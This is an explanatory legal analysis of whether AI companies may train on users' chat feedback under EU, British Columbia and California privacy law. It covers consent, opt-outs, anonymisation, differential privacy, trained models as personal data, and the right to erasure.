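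A thumbs-down on a recipe expresses an opinion about the recipe, which makes it hard to treat as consent to training. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered a website where people clicked a button to enter a lottery and a pre-ticked box recorded their agreement to cookies. The court held that the click was not consent to cookies, because consent must relate to the particular use of data, and a company can't infer it from an action the person took for another purpose. A thumbs-down is more closely related to training than entering a lottery is to cookies, but it has hardly anything to do with a question about antidepressants that the user asked twenty minutes earlier.

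For consent to be valid, users also have to be informed before they click. A sentence on a help page doesn't inform someone who has never opened it. A short notice beside the button would be much better, provided it made clear that the company would take the whole conversation. Even then, a thumbs-down alone would not be explicit consent to use health data, because the user would have made no statement about the use of that data.

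The earlier opt-out makes the company's position worse because it has to show that one click reversed a clear instruction, when the person probably didn't realize the two were connected.

OpenAI has a better argument, at least in Europe, where it doesn't rely on consent for training. It could say that legitimate interests also cover rated conversations and that the opt-out never applied to them. The help page describes this exception, but the option in OpenAI's privacy portal reads "do not train on my content", and an ordinary person would take that to include a conversation they later rated. An opt-out with an exception that people overlook also falls short of the unconditional one that the EDPB suggests. If a regulator treated the opt-out as a formal objection under the GDPR, OpenAI would need compelling grounds to continue, and wanting one more training example is unlikely to be enough.

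British Columbia's law recognizes implicit consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the individual voluntarily provides the information for that purpose. The rating might meet this test, but the conversation would not, because the user typed it to get an answer. The law also treats a person as consenting if the company gives notice and the person doesn't decline within a reasonable time. A user who has opted out has already declined, so the company would need to give a new notice and another real chance to refuse. It would also have to show that the use was reasonable given how sensitive the conversation was.

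California's definition of consent is close to the GDPR's and excludes agreement to broad terms of use. However, a company there needs consent only if training would surprise people. Training on feedback might not surprise the average user, but it would surprise many who had opted out. Under federal law, the question would be whether the opt-out misled them. A plain warning beside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons would probably protect the company, but an exception to the opt-out that appears only on a help page might not.

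Valid consent wouldn't be hard to design. Clicking the thumb could send only the rating. The app could then ask whether the user also wants to share the conversation for training, show which messages it would include, and leave the box unticked. A user could share the messages about the recipe and leave out those about the antidepressant. Fewer people would agree, and they might not be typical users, so the company would get less data, and it might be more biased. Those drawbacks are real, but they don't legally justify counting silence as agreement.

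A user also can't consent on behalf of other people mentioned in a conversation. If someone asks for advice about a sister's drinking or pastes in a client's letter, the conversation contains personal data about the sister or the client. However clearly the user agreed, the company needs another legal basis to use that data or has to remove those details.

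## Do noise and de-identification take feedback outside privacy law?

Adding noise can take a published count of ratings outside privacy law, but removing the user's ID from a conversation rarely does so in the EU. A trained model may be anonymous, but the company has to show that it is. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company needs no consent or other legal ground to use them, can keep them indefinitely, and doesn't have to delete them on request.

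The most detailed European guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that updates an opinion from 2014. The public could comment on it until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the details may still change.

### Who counts as identifiable?

Under the GDPR, data are personal if they relate to someone who is identified or identifiable. Identifying people doesn't require knowing their names, only telling them apart from others so that someone could treat them differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so the combination identifies that person.

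The test covers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The risk of identification has to be insignificant, not zero, for example because identifying the person would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. The EDPB applies this strictly. The people to consider may include rogue employees, hackers and intelligence agencies, and a company shouldn't assume that nobody would be motivated to try. A contract that forbids identification can only supplement technical protection. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification easier, and data that were anonymous can become personal again.

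It proposes three criteria for anonymity. The data should contain no combination of details unique to one person, and nobody should be able to link them to other records about the same person or infer anything meaningful about a particular person from them. Data that meet all three criteria are safely anonymous. If the data fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further.

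### The ruling on coded comments

In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU held in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with a random code in place of each name. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution* explains that the SRB had filtered and grouped the comments, and that Deloitte couldn't see the records linking codes to people. Some commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte.

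The court held that the comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key to the codes. They might not be for Deloitte, if it could neither undo the coding nor identify people by comparing the comments with other information. But the SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty applies when an organization collects the data and depends on what the collector knows. The court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. (The case was about the privacy rules for EU bodies, which define personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.)

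A thumbs-down is an opinion too, so it relates to the user who gave it. The maker of an assistant also has to tell users that outside annotators will receive their conversations, even if the annotators can't identify anyone. The ruling gives those annotators limited freedom, because the EDPB says that a firm working on another company's behalf has to judge whether data is personal from that company's perspective. If Google can identify the users, its contractors are handling personal data. A university that receives the same conversations for independent research would instead consider whether it could identify the users itself.

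The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would have gone further than the court, making data non-personal for any organization that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The court treats such data as indirectly personal for the organization that passes them on. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) defended the Commission's approach, but EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject it because it would significantly weaken data protection.

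The agreed position of the Council of the EU keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports, and adds text on pseudonymization, which means replacing names with codes or otherwise separating data from identities. A Council working paper proposed moving part of the explanation of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's preamble into its binding articles. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*), so the existing definition will probably survive. The Commission's version would have made little difference to an assistant's maker, which usually knows its own users, but it might have taken the conversations outside privacy law for other companies that receive them.

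### California asks for promises

The California Consumer Privacy Act exempts "deidentified" information, meaning information that can't reasonably be used to infer something about a particular consumer or otherwise be linked to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and contractually require recipients to follow the same rules. California makes these commitments a condition of the exemption, whereas European regulators treat a contract as an extra safeguard. A conversation whose contents reveal who wrote it doesn't qualify, even if the business makes these commitments.

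The act separately exempts aggregate information about groups of consumers if nobody can reasonably link it to a person or household.

### A conversation with the user ID removed

Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses feedback, which makes a conversation harder to trace but usually doesn't make it anonymous. If the original is still in the user's chat history, Anthropic could match the feedback copy to it by searching for a single sentence. Even if the user has deleted the original, the details in a long conversation can still identify the writer.

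A few conversations would count as anonymous. For example, if someone asks for the capital of Peru and gives the answer a thumbs-up, the record is anonymous once the ID and other technical traces are removed. But the EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If a filter leaves one user in a million identifiable, the company has to treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it separates the identifiable records from the rest. The EDPB also tells companies not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable.

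California's test would probably give the same result for a long and personal conversation, because a relative or colleague could recognize the author.

### A randomized rating

A randomized rating that arrives with an account ID is still personal data, because it belongs to a known user. The noise only makes it less reliable. Suppose 80% of ratings are thumbs-up and a user's device reports "down" after randomizing the rating at ε = 1. The chance that the user disliked the answer is only 40%. The company could argue that it can't infer the rating with enough confidence to treat the user differently, but it still knows that this person used the assistant and rated an answer.

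A thumbs-up or thumbs-down that arrives without an ID, an IP address or a conversation is probably anonymous, with or without added noise, because millions of other people sent the same rating. Removing the link to the user therefore matters more legally than adding noise. Noise is still useful if someone later restores the link, or if a company has to keep reports linked to users to catch people who send false ones.

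### A count released with differential privacy

Totals can also be personal data if someone can subtract one from another to learn about a single person, as the EDPB shows with engineers' salaries. Sometimes one total is enough. If an employer's dashboard shows that all six members of a team gave the company's new assistant a thumbs-down, their manager knows how each of them rated it.

Noise with a small ε prevents this, since the true count could be four or five. The result is very likely anonymous in the EU and would probably qualify as aggregate information in California.

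The EDPB also describes a test for whether an inference depends on a particular person's data, and the test is very close to the definition of differential privacy. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without that person, and A the anonymization process. If an inference about the person works the same way on A(D) and A(D′), it comes from knowledge about the population, not from that person's data. Differential privacy limits how much A(D) and A(D′) can differ.

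The comparison removes all of a person's records at once, so the matching guarantee covers everything from one user rather than each rating or conversation separately.

### A trained model

In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model contains no personal data, because it stores statistical relationships between fragments of words, not the texts themselves. On this view, people can demand changes to the training data or to the model's answers, but have no claim on the weights.

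In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected the idea that noise and de-identification always take feedback outside privacy law. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract data about people in the training set from the model, or that queries could reveal such data, even by accident. The company has to document that its model meets this test. Regulators can look at how it chose and filtered the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks.

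There is a fairly good case that a reward model kept inside the company falls outside privacy law. It produces scores, not text, so it can't output a phone number. Its scores might still allow membership inference, which the EDPB counts as a risk because being in a dataset can itself be revealing. Private training limits that risk. The case is much weaker for an assistant fine-tuned on the text of users' conversations, especially if anyone can download its weights.

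Since January 2025, California's privacy act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This would cover an assistant that can repeat a user's address, but probably not a reward model that produces only scores.

If a model really is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, even if the company trained it unlawfully. The EDPB accepts this in Opinion 28/2024, although regulators can still punish the unlawful training. The rule gives companies a reason to make models that reveal nobody's data, but it may also let a company take conversations without a legal ground and keep most of the benefit.

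### Have regulators accepted an ε?

Regulators accept that differential privacy can produce anonymous data, but the main European guidance doesn't specify a sufficient ε. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says the output can be anonymous if the company adds enough noise. In 2014, the EDPB's predecessor said that a company had to treat even differentially private results as personal data while it kept the originals. The EDPB seems to abandon that view in its new draft, which accepts that data can be anonymous even if the company keeps the originals. But digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that the draft doesn't tell companies when to use differential privacy.

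The argument for accepting differential privacy as anonymization is strong. A company that only removes names has to guess what other information an attacker might have, now or in ten years. The limit set by differential privacy holds whatever the attacker knows, and it covers unusual people as well as typical ones. Differential privacy also permits findings about groups, as the EDPB's test does.

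It is hard to decide how small ε has to be. If the law required A(D) and A(D′) to be exactly alike, only ε = 0 would pass, and the result would be useless. The EDPB suggests a more practical standard, based on whether the data change an observer's belief about a person enough to affect how the observer acts. Suppose an insurer would treat a customer differently if it thought the customer was more likely than not to have diabetes. If the insurer initially puts the probability at 10%, its estimate can't rise above 50% as long as ε is at most ln 9, or about 2.2. If it starts at 40%, ε can be at most ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

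The right number therefore depends on what observers already believe and what they might do. Companies could also easily evade a single official ε if it renewed with each release, as Apple's budgets did every day. But without any number, companies are unsure whether a costly safeguard will count under privacy law, and others can advertise an ε of 16 as privacy. A yearly limit on each person's total ε would be more useful than a limit on each release.

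### The noise needs a legal ground too

A company still has to process personal data to produce an anonymous result. The EDPB says that anonymization needs a legal ground, and also one of the special exceptions if the data include sensitive subjects such as health. Private training also processes the original text before adding any noise, so a company can't justify using it on the chats of people who have opted out by arguing that the finished model contains nothing about them.

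This can seem perverse because it puts a legal obstacle in front of a step that protects people. The EDPB reduces this obstacle by presuming that anonymization has the same legal ground as the processing before it, if both are part of the same activity and serve the same purpose. This helps a company that counts errors to keep its service running, but it helps less with training, which has a different purpose from answering the user's question. A company that relies on legitimate interests strengthens its case if it anonymizes the data immediately and deletes the originals.

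When an app adds noise to ratings on the user's device, the company that writes the app is probably still responsible for that step, even though it never receives the true ratings, because it decides why and how to randomize them. The Court of Justice has held that an organization can be jointly responsible for processing personal data without having access to them.

### Deleting a conversation that has shaped a model

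Under the GDPR, people can demand that a company erase their data if they withdraw consent, if they successfully object to its use, or if the company used it unlawfully. This right clearly covers the stored conversation and any copy in a training set. If the company has removed the user's ID and can no longer tell whose conversation it is, the company can refuse unless the user provides information that identifies the conversation. A user who saved the conversation could quote an unusual sentence for the company to search for.

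A user's right to erasure covers the reward model only if the model still contains the user's personal data. If nobody can learn anything about the user from the model, the user has no claim on its weights, even though the user's conversation changed them slightly. If someone can, the company may have to retrain the model or find another way to remove the data. Retraining is realistic for a small reward model, but an assistant already trained on the old model's scores would keep whatever it had learned from them.

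Companies promise less than this. When Anthropic began training on consumers' chats in 2025, it said that if users later switched training off, it would leave their stored chats out of future training, but that the chats would stay in models already trained and in training already under way. OpenAI's help page that year said that the company deleted chats within 30 days, unless it had already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or had to keep them for security or legal reasons. Under the European test, many of the de-identified chats would still be personal data, and users could ask for erasure if they could identify which chats were theirs. California's right to deletion wouldn't cover these chats if they met the state's standard for de-identification.

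Differential privacy can partly substitute for removing a user's influence from a model. If the guarantee covers everything from one user at ε = 0.1, retraining without their data would change very little. At ε = 8, the guarantee is too weak for the company to credibly claim that the user's data had no effect on the model. In either case, the company would still have to delete the stored conversation.
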